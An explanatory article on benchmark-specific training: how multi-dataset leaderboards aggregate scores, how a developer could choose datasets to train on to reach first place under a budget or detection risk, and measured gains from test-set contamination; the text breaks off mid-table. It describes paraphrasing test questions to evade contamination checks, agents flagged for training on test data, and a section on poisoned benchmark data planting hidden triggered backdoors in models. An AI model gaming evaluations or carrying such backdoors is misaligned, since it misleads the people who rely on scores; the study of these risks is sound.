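# Benchmark-specific training: choosing which benchmarks to train on to top a multi-dataset leaderboard

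## How multi-dataset leaderboards rank models, and what it means to train on them

Benchmark-specific training means deliberately training an AI model on a leaderboard's datasets, or on data made to match them. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. Many leaderboards combine several tests into one ranking, because a model that does well at arithmetic may do badly at law or at writing software. A developer can sometimes reach first place by raising a model's scores on only some of the datasets, and training on a dataset is a direct way to raise the score on it.

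*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) links leaderboard rank to commercial adoption and treats the developer's choice of datasets as a problem with an exact answer. The answer depends on all the models' scores and on how the leaderboard combines them.

### The score matrix

Every multi-dataset leaderboard is based on a score matrix, with one row for each model and one column for each dataset. Each cell holds one model's score on one dataset, often the share of questions it answered correctly, on a scale from 0 to 1. The evaluator applies the same procedure to every model so that the scores within a column are comparable.

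A dataset here is any component with its own score, and it may be much smaller than a whole benchmark. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, has 57 subjects, and each can be a separate column. Gordienko and colleagues analyse two matrices, one with 22 models and the 57 MMLU subjects, and the other with 4,507 models and 24 reasoning tasks from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard.

The invented leaderboard below has four models and five datasets, so it is small enough to work through by hand. Later sections use it again. T is the target model, whose developer wants first place.

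| Model | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (target) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.35 |

T is last on every dataset, though by very different margins. On D4 it is only 0.02 behind C and 0.15 behind the leader. On D5 every model does badly, and T scores 0.20.

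### Four aggregation rules

An aggregation rule turns the score matrix into one ranking. The simplest is the **arithmetic mean**, which is the sum of a model's scores divided by the number of datasets. Model A's scores add up to 3.60, which gives a mean of 0.72. The means for B, C and T are 0.68, 0.604 and 0.51. Some leaderboards use a weighted mean, in which certain datasets count more than others.

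The **median** is the middle score when a model's scores are sorted. A's sorted scores are 0.40, 0.75, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.85, so its median is 0.80. The medians of B, C and T are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.55. When the number of datasets is even, Gordienko and colleagues take the higher of the two middle scores. A single extreme score has little effect on the median, but the median discards information, and many models on a large leaderboard may share the same one.

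**Mean win rate** is based on how models rank on each dataset. A model's win rate on a dataset is the share of models it equals or beats there, and the leaderboard averages these shares over all the datasets. Gordienko and colleagues count the model itself among those it equals, so with four models and no ties, first place on a dataset is worth 1, second 0.75, third 0.5 and last 0.25. Model A is first on D1 to D4 and second on D5, so its mean win rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.75) / 5 = 0.95.

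Definitions of win rate vary slightly. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) counts only strict wins, which would give A a win rate of 0.70. If there are no ties, this lowers every win rate by the same amount (here 0.25) and doesn't change the models' order.

A similar method is the **Borda count**, a voting method that Jean-Charles de Borda described in 1781. With *n* models, the best on a dataset receives *n* − 1 points, the next *n* − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. Models are ranked by their total points across all datasets. Each point represents one rival beaten on one dataset, so the Borda count and mean win rate rank the models identically when no scores are tied. In the example, A has 14 points, B has 10, C has 6 and T has none.

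**Pairwise majority** ranks one model above another if the first does at least as well as the second on at least half the datasets, which means at least three of the five here. A does at least as well as B on four datasets and beats both C and T on all five. B does at least as well as C on four, and C beats T on all five. To top a leaderboard under this rule, a model has to pass this test against every other model. Voting theorists call such a model a weak Condorcet winner.

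| Model | Mean | Median | Mean win rate | Borda points | Rivals it passes the majority test against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 14 | 3 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 0.604 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 6 | 1 |
| T | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

All the rules rank the models in the order A, B, C, T. A tie for first place counts as topping the leaderboard, so T would only need to match A, provided that no other model was higher.

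A change in one score can break this agreement. If B scored 0.80 on D5 instead of 0.55, its mean would rise to 0.73 and it would lead the leaderboard under the arithmetic mean. Its median would rise only to 0.75, still below A's 0.80. Its mean win rate and majority comparisons would not change, because B is already the best model on D5 and the size of its lead doesn't affect either measure.

Zhang and Hardt call a leaderboard cardinal if it combines the scores themselves, for example by taking their mean or median. They call it ordinal if it uses only the order of the models on each dataset, as mean win rate, the Borda count and pairwise majority do. This matters to a developer because a large gain on one dataset can raise a model's mean score considerably, but under an ordinal rule further gains on a dataset don't help once the model ranks first on it.

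A mean over datasets with different scales can give one dataset far more influence than the organisers intended. Even when the scales match, one dataset may be easier to improve on than another, and the mean then favours models that improve on the easier one. Ordinal rules avoid the problem of scale, but they are subject to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. In the version that Zhang and Hardt state for benchmarks, no ordinal rule that handles every possible set of rankings can meet three modest requirements together: no single dataset determines the outcome on its own, a model ahead on every dataset finishes ahead overall, and the order of two models does not depend on which other models are present.

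Mean win rate fails the last of these, as an example from Zhang and Hardt illustrates. Three models, X, Y and Z, compete on nine datasets:

- on four datasets the order is X, Y, Z;
- on three it is Y, Z, X;
- on two it is Z, X, Y.

X and Y each win ten comparisons and share first place, while Z wins seven. A fourth model then joins and finishes below Y on all nine datasets but below X on only six. Y gains nine wins and X gains six, so Y takes the lead alone, although X, Y and Z have not changed.

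Under pairwise majority, the newcomer could not have changed the comparison between X and Y. But that rule can fail to produce a winner, as it does on the same nine datasets. X is ahead of Y on six, Y is ahead of Z on seven, and Z is ahead of X on five, so each model loses to one of the others.

### What leaderboards use in 2026

Prominent leaderboards differ in their rules and in how much of their test material is public. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October. The index is a weighted mean of nine evaluations, with weights from 5% to 15%, and 60% of the weight is on private test sets or held-out answers. A one-point gain on FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test, raises the index three times as much as a one-point gain on GDP.pdf, a public test of reading long documents. One evaluation produces Elo ratings, which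 come from head-to-head comparisons, and Artificial Analysis converts these to a scale from 0 to 1 before averaging. MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into numerical vectors, uses the Borda count on public datasets and shows how many of them each model's developer kept out of training. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* is a testing framework with a family of leaderboards, built largely on public datasets such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA. HELM began with mean win rate and later moved towards mean scores. When Stanford CRFM published an Arabic leaderboard in December 2025, it began the results with the model that had the highest mean score. HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 1, 2026.

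### Test questions, training splits and similar data

"Training on a benchmark" can mean three things, and they differ in what the model encounters before the test.

**Training on the test set** means training on the same questions that the evaluator will score. A model can then reproduce memorised answers, so its score is a poor measure of how it would do on new questions. Researchers agree that this breaks the rules. It can also happen by accident, when a developer collects text from the web that includes a copy of the test. The accident is usually called data contamination, whereas benchmark-specific training is deliberate.

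**Training on the official training split** means using the part of a benchmark's question collection that its makers released for training, while they reserved the rest for the test. The model learns the subject matter, the question format and the conventions for answering, without being trained on the test questions. This was how people used benchmarks for most of the history of machine learning, but it gives an advantage on a leaderboard where only some developers do it.

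**Training on the test task** means training on data of the same kind as the test, without the test questions. An official training split is the closest match, but developers can also collect or write similar material. The term comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024), which uses it for a range of practices that apply knowledge of the test during training. Some developers, including those of Qwen and OLMo 1.7, add instruction examples or question-and-answer templates to the pretraining data. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text to look more like the tasks used to test models. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 used benchmarks more indirectly, choosing their mixtures of training data partly by comparing the scores that different mixtures produced.

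A dataset's label sometimes doesn't make clear whether it is a benchmark's official training split or just similar data. The public repository for MMLU, for example, includes an "auxiliary" training set of about 100,000 examples, which consists of the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. A developer might mistake it for part of MMLU, but a model trained on it practises answering multiple-choice questions without seeing any of MMLU's own.

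Practice of this kind can raise scores even when no test question has leaked. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models from before and after November 2023 on two further benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. These tests are usually scored by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the text of each possible answer. With that method, newer models did no better than would be expected from older ones that had used similar amounts of computing power. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models did better than the older ones. Because the advantage appeared only after the format changed, more practice with multiple-choice questions is a more likely explanation than memorised test questions.

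Developers can check for training on the test set by comparing their training data with the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) does this for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. It compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The search covers identical passages, near-duplicates, and paraphrases, because a close paraphrase of a test question can give away almost as much as the question itself. Such a comparison addresses copying, but it cannot settle how similar the training tasks are to the benchmarks in type. A developer could pass it with thousands of new tasks written in the style of the test.

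Keeping test questions private hides them from developers, but developers can still produce similar ones from a published description or a sample. Artificial Analysis, for example, keeps most of its knowledge test AA-Omniscience private but releases a public subset on which models get similar overall results.

Researchers disagree about how much of this deserves blame. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, since much research aims to make models better at the tasks that tests represent. They object to comparing models that have had different amounts of it. Gordienko and colleagues call benchmark-specific training manipulation, by which they chiefly mean training on the evaluation datasets themselves. But "manipulation" is also a technical term in voting theory, and their calculations do not depend on whether the developer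 did anything wrong. The calculations require only that training raises the target model's score on the chosen datasets, so a given rise has the same effect on the ranking whether it comes from permitted practice or memorised answers.

### How the choice of training data passed to developers

Older benchmarks gave developers much less choice over training data. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) describes the traditional arrangement, in which a benchmark came with a fixed training set and a separate test set. The best-known example is ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind much of the progress in computer vision during the 2010s. Because everyone trained on the same photographs, a higher score probably reflected a better method, which was what the competition was meant to measure.

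Language models do not fit this arrangement well. A developer trains a general model on an enormous body of text, and many organisations then test it on many skills. The makers of a physics or law test cannot realistically prescribe what data a general model is trained on, so many influential benchmarks supply little more than test questions and a scoring method. Chen and colleagues point out that this leaves the choice of training data to the developer, and that a benchmark's rules often do not forbid training on the test task.

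Going back to a common training set would be very hard. Most developers of recent models do not publish their training data, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues judge that retraining every model on the same data with the same computing budget would be infeasible and far too expensive. A leaderboard score therefore reflects both a model's general capability and the effort its developer put into that test, and the ranking does not show how much each contributed. A developer can also train heavily for one dataset and not at all for another.

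## Stating the developer's problem: choices, costs and budget

Gordienko and colleagues formalize this freedom as the Benchmark-Specific Training Problem. A developer has one model to promote, can see every model's scores, and has a limited budget. The problem is to determine whether the developer can, within that budget, train the model on a set of the leaderboard's datasets that would put it in first place.

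### The problem and its notation

Stating the problem requires the score matrix, the aggregation rule and two numbers for each dataset: the most that training could raise the target model's score on it, and what that training would cost.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the four-model example |
|---|---|---|
| *n*, *m* | numbers of models and datasets | 4 and 5 |
| T | the target model | T |
| φ(X, D) | score of model X on dataset D before any benchmark-specific training, from 0 to 1 | φ(T, D4) = 0.70 |
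| *G*(D) | maximal gain: the most that training could raise T's score on D | no more than 0.30 on D4 |
| *g*(D) | the gain that the developer actually achieves, from 0 to *G*(D) | the developer's choice |
| *c*(D) | cost of training T on D, always above zero | *c*(D3) = 4 |
| β | budget: the most the developer can spend in total | 5 |
| *S* | the set of datasets on which the developer trains T | for example, D1 and D2 |

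Training on *S* raises T's score on each chosen dataset from φ(T, D) to φ(T, D) + *g*(D), and the aggregation rule then ranks all the models again. The answer to the problem is yes if at least one set *S* meets both of these conditions:

- the costs *c*(D) of the datasets in *S* add up to no more than β;
- T is first in the new ranking, alone or tied.

The example has the following costs, in arbitrary units, and a budget of 5.

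| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Training on all five datasets would cost 14. Of the 32 possible sets, counting the empty one, only 11 fit within the budget of 5. D5, where T has the most room to improve, costs more than the budget by itself. A developer who chooses D3 can add D1 or D4 but not both. The only set of three within budget is D1, D2 and D4, which costs 4.

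### What the developer controls and what stays fixed

The developer decides which datasets to train on and how hard to push T's score on each. Gordienko and colleagues hold three other things fixed:

- **Rivals' scores.** Training T has no effect on how many questions another model answers correctly. The calculation also assumes that no rival responds by training on the same datasets and that no new model joins.
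- **The evaluation procedure.** The developer can't raise T's score by negotiating an easier test.
- **T's scores on the other datasets.** Training on D1 neither helps nor harms T on D2. In practice it might do either, and Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the developer.

The developer must also know the scores. This is realistic when a leaderboard publishes results for every dataset, but harder when the test is private and the organisers release only an overall score.

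The target model is fixed too, although a developer may be able to build it in several sizes. Size affects the starting scores, the possible gains and the costs. Gordienko and colleagues propose solving the problem once for each available size and taking the best result.

### Affordable, smallest and cheapest sets

Whether a developer can afford a set of datasets that is enough to top the leaderboard is a yes-or-no question. An organiser may care more about the smallest number of datasets that would be enough, and a developer about the lowest cost. The smallest such set may not be the cheapest.

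In the example, suppose that training gives T a perfect score on any chosen dataset, as Gordienko and colleagues assume in their experiments, and that the leaderboard uses the arithmetic mean. Model A's scores add up to 3.60 and T's to 2.55, so T needs a total gain of 1.05 to match A.

- **Is there a set within the budget?** Yes. D1, D2 and D4 cost 4, and perfect scores on them would add 0.40 + 0.45 + 0.30 = 1.15.
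- **What is the smallest set?** It has two datasets. No dataset offers more than 0.80 by itself, but D1 and D5 together offer 1.20, at a cost of 7.
- **What is the cheapest set?** It is D1, D2 and D4 again. No set that costs 3 or less offers more than 0.85.

The cheapest set that offers enough is larger than the smallest one because every pair that offers enough includes the expensive D5. Once the developer knows the lowest cost, they can answer the yes-or-no question for any budget. Here the lowest cost is 4, so the answer is yes for a budget of at least 4 and no otherwise.

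Gordienko and colleagues call the size of the smallest set the **instance-level robustness**, *k*. It is 0 if T is already on top and infinite if no set would put T there. Because *k* depends on the target model and the aggregation rule as well as the leaderboard, it can be 2 for a strong model and 20 for a weak one on the same leaderboard.

Counting datasets is the same as giving each of them a cost of 1. *k* then depends only on the scores and the rule, so an organiser can calculate it without knowing a developer's finances. Counting also suits auditors, because methods for detecting contamination look for particular datasets in the training data. But *k* can mislead someone who wants to know how cheaply a developer could reach the top. In the example, *k* is 2 and every pair of datasets that works exceeds the budget, but the developer can still reach first place by training on three cheap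 datasets.

### Why the developer pushes each score as far as possible

If a dataset's cost is the same however far T's score rises, the developer might as well aim for the largest gain. On D4, for example, T needs a gain of 0.02 to equal C, 0.05 to equal B and 0.15 to equal A, and each of these gains costs 1.

For rules that use only rankings, this argument requires the rule to be monotone, which means that moving a model up on one dataset never moves it down overall. Mean win rate, the Borda count and pairwise majority are monotone. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, isn't, because extra support can occasionally make a winner lose.

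Suppose the rule is monotone and a plan puts T on top. Raising T's gain on each chosen dataset to the maximum doesn't change the cost, and T ranks at least as high as before on every dataset, so T stays on top. The developer can therefore ignore plans with partial gains and set *g*(D) = *G*(D) on each chosen dataset. The same is true of the mean and the median, because raising a score can't lower either of them.

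Gordienko and colleagues also assume that the maximal gain is always large enough to put T first on the dataset. Their formulas for pairwise majority need this assumption, but those for the mean, the median and mean win rate also work with smaller gains. On D5, T would need to rise from 0.20 to 0.55 just to equal B, so the assumption may be optimistic for difficult datasets.

### How realistic is a flat price?

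The flat price connects the problem to **shift bribery**, a voting problem in which someone pays voters to move one candidate up their rankings. Here the datasets are the voters, the models are the candidates, and T is the briber's preferred candidate. *Prices Matter for the Parameterized Complexity of Shift Bribery* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) gives each voter a price function, which sets the cost of moving the candidate up one place, two places and so on. The paper mentions training on a particular racing circuit as a legitimate equivalent of the bribe.

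Their price functions include all-or-nothing prices, under which a voter charges the same for any move, and unit prices, under which every place costs 1. Under convex prices, each further place costs at least as much as the one before. For T on D4, these could be:

| Prices | Up one place | Up two places | Up three places |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Convex (one possibility) | 1 | 3 | 6 |

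Gordienko and colleagues use all-or-nothing prices. *Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery* (2019) explains that a solution is then a set of voters, since moving the candidate all the way to the top costs nothing extra. Under unit or convex prices, the developer would also have to decide how far to move up on each dataset. For example, passing one rival on each of three datasets might be a better use of 3 units than passing all three rivals on D4.

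A flat cost is most plausible for training on the test set. In experiments on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that a single copy of the test set in the training data took models below the error that the researchers estimated would remain with unlimited computing power and clean data. Keeping this advantage may require some care, because further training on fresh data diluted it and fine-tuning on the benchmark's training data could overwrite the memorised test problems. The models were also small, with at most 344 million parameters.

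For training on similar data, the price is more likely to rise with the gain, which is why Chen and colleagues assume convex costs. A flat price may understate the cost of large gains. Since the developer in this problem always seeks the largest gain, the error could be substantial.

### What a cost can stand for

Computing time is the easiest cost to price. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to improve small language models on one benchmark at a time. Each agent had ten hours on an H100, a powerful processor for AI training. At $2.50 to $3 an hour, the processor cost at most about $30 for each pair of model and benchmark. In one run, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 raised Gemma-3-4B's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 0% to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost another $4.62 in Claude fees.

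The same amount of computing time can produce very different gains on different benchmarks. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average score on BFCL, which tests whether models can call software functions correctly, from 1.5% to 75.9%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, they raised it only from 1.7% to 5.0%. A developer therefore needs to estimate *c*(D) and *G*(D) separately, because a dataset that takes a lot of computing time to train on won't necessarily bring a large gain.

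Prices also go out of date quickly. In March 2026, the best agent in Rank and colleagues' tests reached a weighted average of 23.2% across seven benchmarks. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 32.9% for Claude Code with Opus 4.8, using the same base models, time limit and number of processors. The base models have at most about 4 billion parameters, and training a much larger one would cost far more.

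Data collection can cost more than computing. A developer can download a benchmark's training split if it is public, but otherwise may have to search for similar questions, generate them with another model or pay specialists to write them. Gordienko and colleagues try the number of test questions as a simple measure of cost. This number ranges from 100 to 1,534 across the MMLU subjects and from 146 to 250 across the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. They caution that it doesn't measure the real cost of including a dataset in training.

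A developer may also have to account for the risk of being caught. Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to look for training on test data, and when it flagged a run, they replaced that run's score with the untrained model's. A developer caught this way loses the whole gain and still has to pay for the training.

A developer can convert probabilities of discovery into costs that add across datasets. If each dataset *D* carries an independent probability *p*(D) of discovery, the chance of escaping discovery altogether is the product of the terms 1 − *p*(D). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the developer can set the cost of each dataset to *c*(D) = −ln(1 − *p*(D)). With a 10% risk on each dataset, this cost is about 0.105. A developer who will accept an overall risk of 20% has a budget of −ln(0.8), or about 0.223, which is enough for two datasets (a combined risk of 19%) but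 not three (27%).

Independence is a doubtful assumption here, because a leaked list of training files could expose every dataset at once. Adding a tenth dataset would then hardly change the risk. The problem has a single budget, so a developer who cares about both money and the risk of discovery has to express them in one unit.

### The risk of poisoned data

Benchmark data can also damage the model. An attacker can poison a dataset by altering some of its examples so that a model trained on it learns a hidden behaviour, which appears only when an input has a certain feature. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, point out that competition for high scores gives attackers an opportunity, because developers want data that improves their results. The attacker could create a benchmark or offer a separate training set for a sound one, so developers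 who never train on test questions are also at risk.

Wu and colleagues tested two small models on three tasks, with five ways for poisoned data to enter training. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations, but the models also learned a hidden behaviour, which they showed on 82% to 100% of new inputs designed to trigger it. In some tests, they used a language model to write new examples based on poisoned test questions and removed any that were too similar to the originals. The hidden behaviour still appeared at least 90% of the time. A developer who judges training data only by score improvement would have accepted the poisoned data in every case.

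Wu and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they did not study how often attackers poison real benchmarks. The attack was much weaker with a training method based on preferences between pairs of answers, where the hidden behaviour appeared at most 30% of the time. A developer could include the risk in *c*(D) as the cost of inspecting the data plus the expected cost of harm from any poisoned data the inspection misses. Data from an unknown supplier would then cost more than data from a trusted one, even if training on them took the same time.

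### When datasets compete for the same training run

Adding up the resources needed for each dataset works best when training on one doesn't interfere with training on another. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) study a practical problem in which the choices do interact. Their system trains one model for the highest average score across six benchmarks within a time limit. It chooses the data sources, how to process them, in what proportions to mix them and the training settings. The number of training examples is fixed, so adding more mathematics leaves less room for programming, a trade-off that separate estimates for each dataset can't represent.

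The training method greatly affected the scores. With Qwen3-1.7B as the model being trained and GPT-5.4 as the agent, Liu and colleagues' system averaged 41.1%, compared with 15.4% for the best existing method. With Qwen3-4B and a different agent, the averages were 53.8% and 40.8%. Two developers who train on the same datasets could therefore achieve very different gains, so a realistic value of *G*(D) depends on the training method as well as the dataset.

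## Estimating how far training raises each score

A developer or an auditor has to estimate the maximal gain *G*(D). Gordienko and colleagues assume a perfect score on every chosen dataset and no change on the others, but experiments since 2023 have found partial gains on the chosen datasets and side effects on the others. The gains range from almost nothing to enough for a perfect score, depending heavily on how closely the training data matches the test and how intensively the model trains on that data.

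### Small models trained on the HELM-lite test sets

Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, tried to beat the best scores on a real leaderboard with very small models. They used HELM-lite, a reduced version of Stanford's HELM with ten public datasets, which HELM calls scenarios. The scenarios include medical exam questions, legal reasoning, translation and mathematics. The researchers took three older families of language models, BART, T5 and GPT-2, in six versions with between 23 million and 220 million parameters, and trained them directly on the test sets. They used two designs:

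- In the one-scenario design, a model trained on the test set of a single scenario and then took all ten tests.
- In the nine-scenario design, a model trained on nine test sets and then took all ten tests, including the one left out.

Training lasted between 5 and 100 passes through the data. The researchers raised the number of passes until a model had clearly memorised its test sets, so high scores on those sets are unsurprising. The more informative findings are that such small models could memorise the sets and that they did so badly outside them.

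In the one-scenario design, a BART model with 69 million parameters scored 89.7% on MMLU after training on MMLU's test set, compared with 80.9% for the best model on the leaderboard on May 1, 2025. BART scored below 3% on each of the other nine scenarios. The smaller T5 model scored 94.7% on the scenario it had trained on and averaged 4.9% on the rest.

The nine-scenario design is closer to the problem of topping a whole leaderboard. These are the results for the same BART model when the researchers left out OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions:

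| Scenario | Best score on the leaderboard, May 2025 (%) | BART, 69 million parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.9 | 88.5 |
| MedQA | 86.3 | 86.5 |
| LegalBench | 75.7 | 99.5 |
| NarrativeQA | 80.4 | 97.8 |
| WMT (translation) | 26.2 | 73.8 |
| GSM8K | 95.6 | 98.0 |
| MATH | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| NQ-Open | 82.9 | 99.4 |
| NQ-Closed | 50.2 | 99.8 |
| OpenBookQA (left out) | 97.2 | 0.0 |
| **Average** | **76.7** | **83.7** |

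The records in the middle column, held by five different models, average 76.7, so no single model on the leaderboard could have averaged more than that. BART averaged 83.7 despite its zero, and even the version with 23 million parameters averaged 81.9.

BART's lead comes mostly from scenarios where the best models still had low scores. On WMT and NQ-Closed together, it beat the records by 97.2 points, which offsets its entire loss on OpenBookQA. The translation score is especially easy to inflate by memorising because it measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation, and a good translator will often choose different words. BART's margin is still too small for it to skip another scenario. If it had not trained on WMT and had scored zero there too, its total would have been 762.9, just below the hypothetical record holder's 767.4.

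The comparison also depends on the aggregation rule. BART would be first on nine scenarios and last on one, while the hypothetical model would be second on nine and first on one. Under mean win rate, the hypothetical model would finish ahead on any leaderboard with more than ten models.

The paper gives the 69-million-parameter BART's score on the unseen scenario as 6.8% in the text but 0 in the main results table. The appendix lists the model's score on each of the ten scenarios when that scenario was left out of training. These scores range from 0 to 14.9% and average 3.7%, so 6.8% matches neither the average nor any single score. All the scores are very low, and some are below chance. On MMLU, where every question has four options, BART scored 8.8%, while random guessing would score about 25%. The model had probably not even learned to answer in the required form.

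### Exact questions, paraphrases and training splits

A developer may not have the test questions, or may not want to risk using them. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compares several levels of access by further training four models, with 1.3 billion to 7 billion parameters, on data progressively closer to the tests. The results below are for LLaMA-2-7B on MMLU, HellaSwag (a test of common sense) and GSM8K (grade-school math word problems).

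| Additional training data | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 55.3 | 13.0 |
| MMLU's auxiliary set | 51.6 | 49.5 | 2.4 |
| Training sets of all the benchmarks | 52.2 | 61.1 | 23.9 |
| The same, with the test prompts | 56.0 | 61.2 | 30.2 |
| The same, with the test questions too | 96.3 | 99.5 | 37.6 |

The test prompts are the instructions and worked examples that an evaluator puts before each question. They contain none of the scored questions, yet training on them added almost 4 points on MMLU and more than 6 on GSM8K. Training on everything except the test questions raised MMLU by 13 points, and adding the questions raised it by another 40. On HellaSwag, too, the test set raised scores far more than legitimate data did. With the test questions, the two models with 1.3 billion parameters beat LLaMA-65B, a model fifty times their size, on most of the tests.

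Paraphrases fall between these levels, and much nearer to the exact questions. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, used a language model to reword test questions until a standard search for shared passages no longer flagged them. They then trained models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the reworded versions. For the larger models:

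| Benchmark | Model | Before | Trained on reworded questions | Trained on exact questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 | 100 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 | 100 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 | 100 |

Training on translated test data also raised scores, though less reliably. Llama 2 13B scored 80.9% on the original English MMLU questions after training on them in Chinese. CodeLlama 13B reached only 48.2% on HumanEval's Python problems after training on solutions translated into C.

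Both teams trained Llama 2 7B on GSM8K's test questions, but it scored 37.6% for Zhou and colleagues and 100% for Yang and colleagues. The most likely explanation is the training method, since Zhou and colleagues mixed those questions with data from all the other benchmarks, while Yang and colleagues trained a separate model for each benchmark. A low score after training on a test set doesn't prove that the maximal gain is small, because the developer may not have trained hard enough.

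### Data that the model sees early in training

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, then put it through shorter rounds of more specialised training (post-training). All the large gains so far came from training at the end of this process. Test questions mixed into the pretraining data raise scores much less.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, pretrained small GPT-2 models from scratch with test data mixed into the text. One copy of the questions with their answers raised MMLU accuracy from 22.9% to 23.1% and the score on SQuAD, a reading test, from 9.1 to 11.5. More copies helped until around ten, when scores on three of the four benchmarks began to fall. With twenty copies, some scores were lower than with none. Models this small score close to chance on MMLU with or without the test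 data, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

Later work found that the effect grows with repetition and fades with further training on other data. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers inserted questions and correct answers from seven benchmarks into a model's pretraining data. The model largely forgot them as training went on, but questions it had seen 144 times still had a measurable effect after it had trained on five times the amount of text usually considered optimal for its size. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* also found that fresh data dilutes the effect, and it reports larger gains in larger models.

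Apparent forgetting may be temporary. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), models' advantage from contaminated pretraining seemed to disappear after training on more clean data, then returned in post-training. Two common post-training methods widened the gap between contaminated and clean models. An auditor who tests a model before post-training could therefore underestimate the gain from contamination.

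### How much practice the model has already had

Training on a test task helps less if a model has already done plenty of it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this with 56 base models (models that have had only pretraining), which had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They split them into models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe practices of this kind in their technical reports. They then fitted the following equation to the scores on MMLU and GSM8K:

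*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing power used for pretraining, and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. Below the threshold *c*, models do no better than guessing, and above it accuracy rises at the rate α. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

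The researchers next trained every model on the same data, with three passes through about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models often improved by more than 10 points and newer ones by much less. After this training, θ was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models' rankings also changed, by an average of 7.7 places and a maximum of 21 on GSM8K, and by an average of 4.8 places and a maximum of 16 on MMLU.

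To check the explanation, they reproduced the gap artificially using only older models. They trained copies of these models on the task data for one pass and compared them with the originals. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones. Further training on the task data for both groups removed the lead.

These results imply that two target models with the same score can differ greatly in how much they would still gain from legitimate practice, because one may already have made most of that gain. An auditor who measures *G*(D) on an old or little-trained model will therefore probably overestimate it for a recent one.

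### Pretraining data that matches the benchmarks

A developer can also raise scores by training on ordinary web pages that resemble benchmark questions, without adding the questions themselves. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduces a method called benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR. It converts examples from the benchmarks' training splits and a sample of 10 million web documents into numerical vectors that represent their meaning. It then ranks the documents by their similarity to each example and scores each document by its best rank. Because the whole collection is far too large to compare document by document, a simple classifier learns to predict these scores and is used to score the collection. The developer then trains on the top 10%.

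The BETR experiments targeted ten common benchmarks, using models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The average score was 66.5 with BETR, against 64.8 with a strong general-purpose quality filter and 63.3 with no filter. These gains are small compared with those from memorising test questions, but a lead of 1.7 points may decide the ranking between closely matched models. BETR also matched the results of existing filters with 35% to 55% of the computing power. Selecting documents by similarity to the test sets instead of the training splits changed the average by only 0.1 points, so access to the test questions hardly mattered.

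Aiming at one benchmark had a much stronger effect. These results are from shorter training runs, on 140 billion tokens:

| Benchmark targeted | MMLU | TriviaQA | WinoGrande | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
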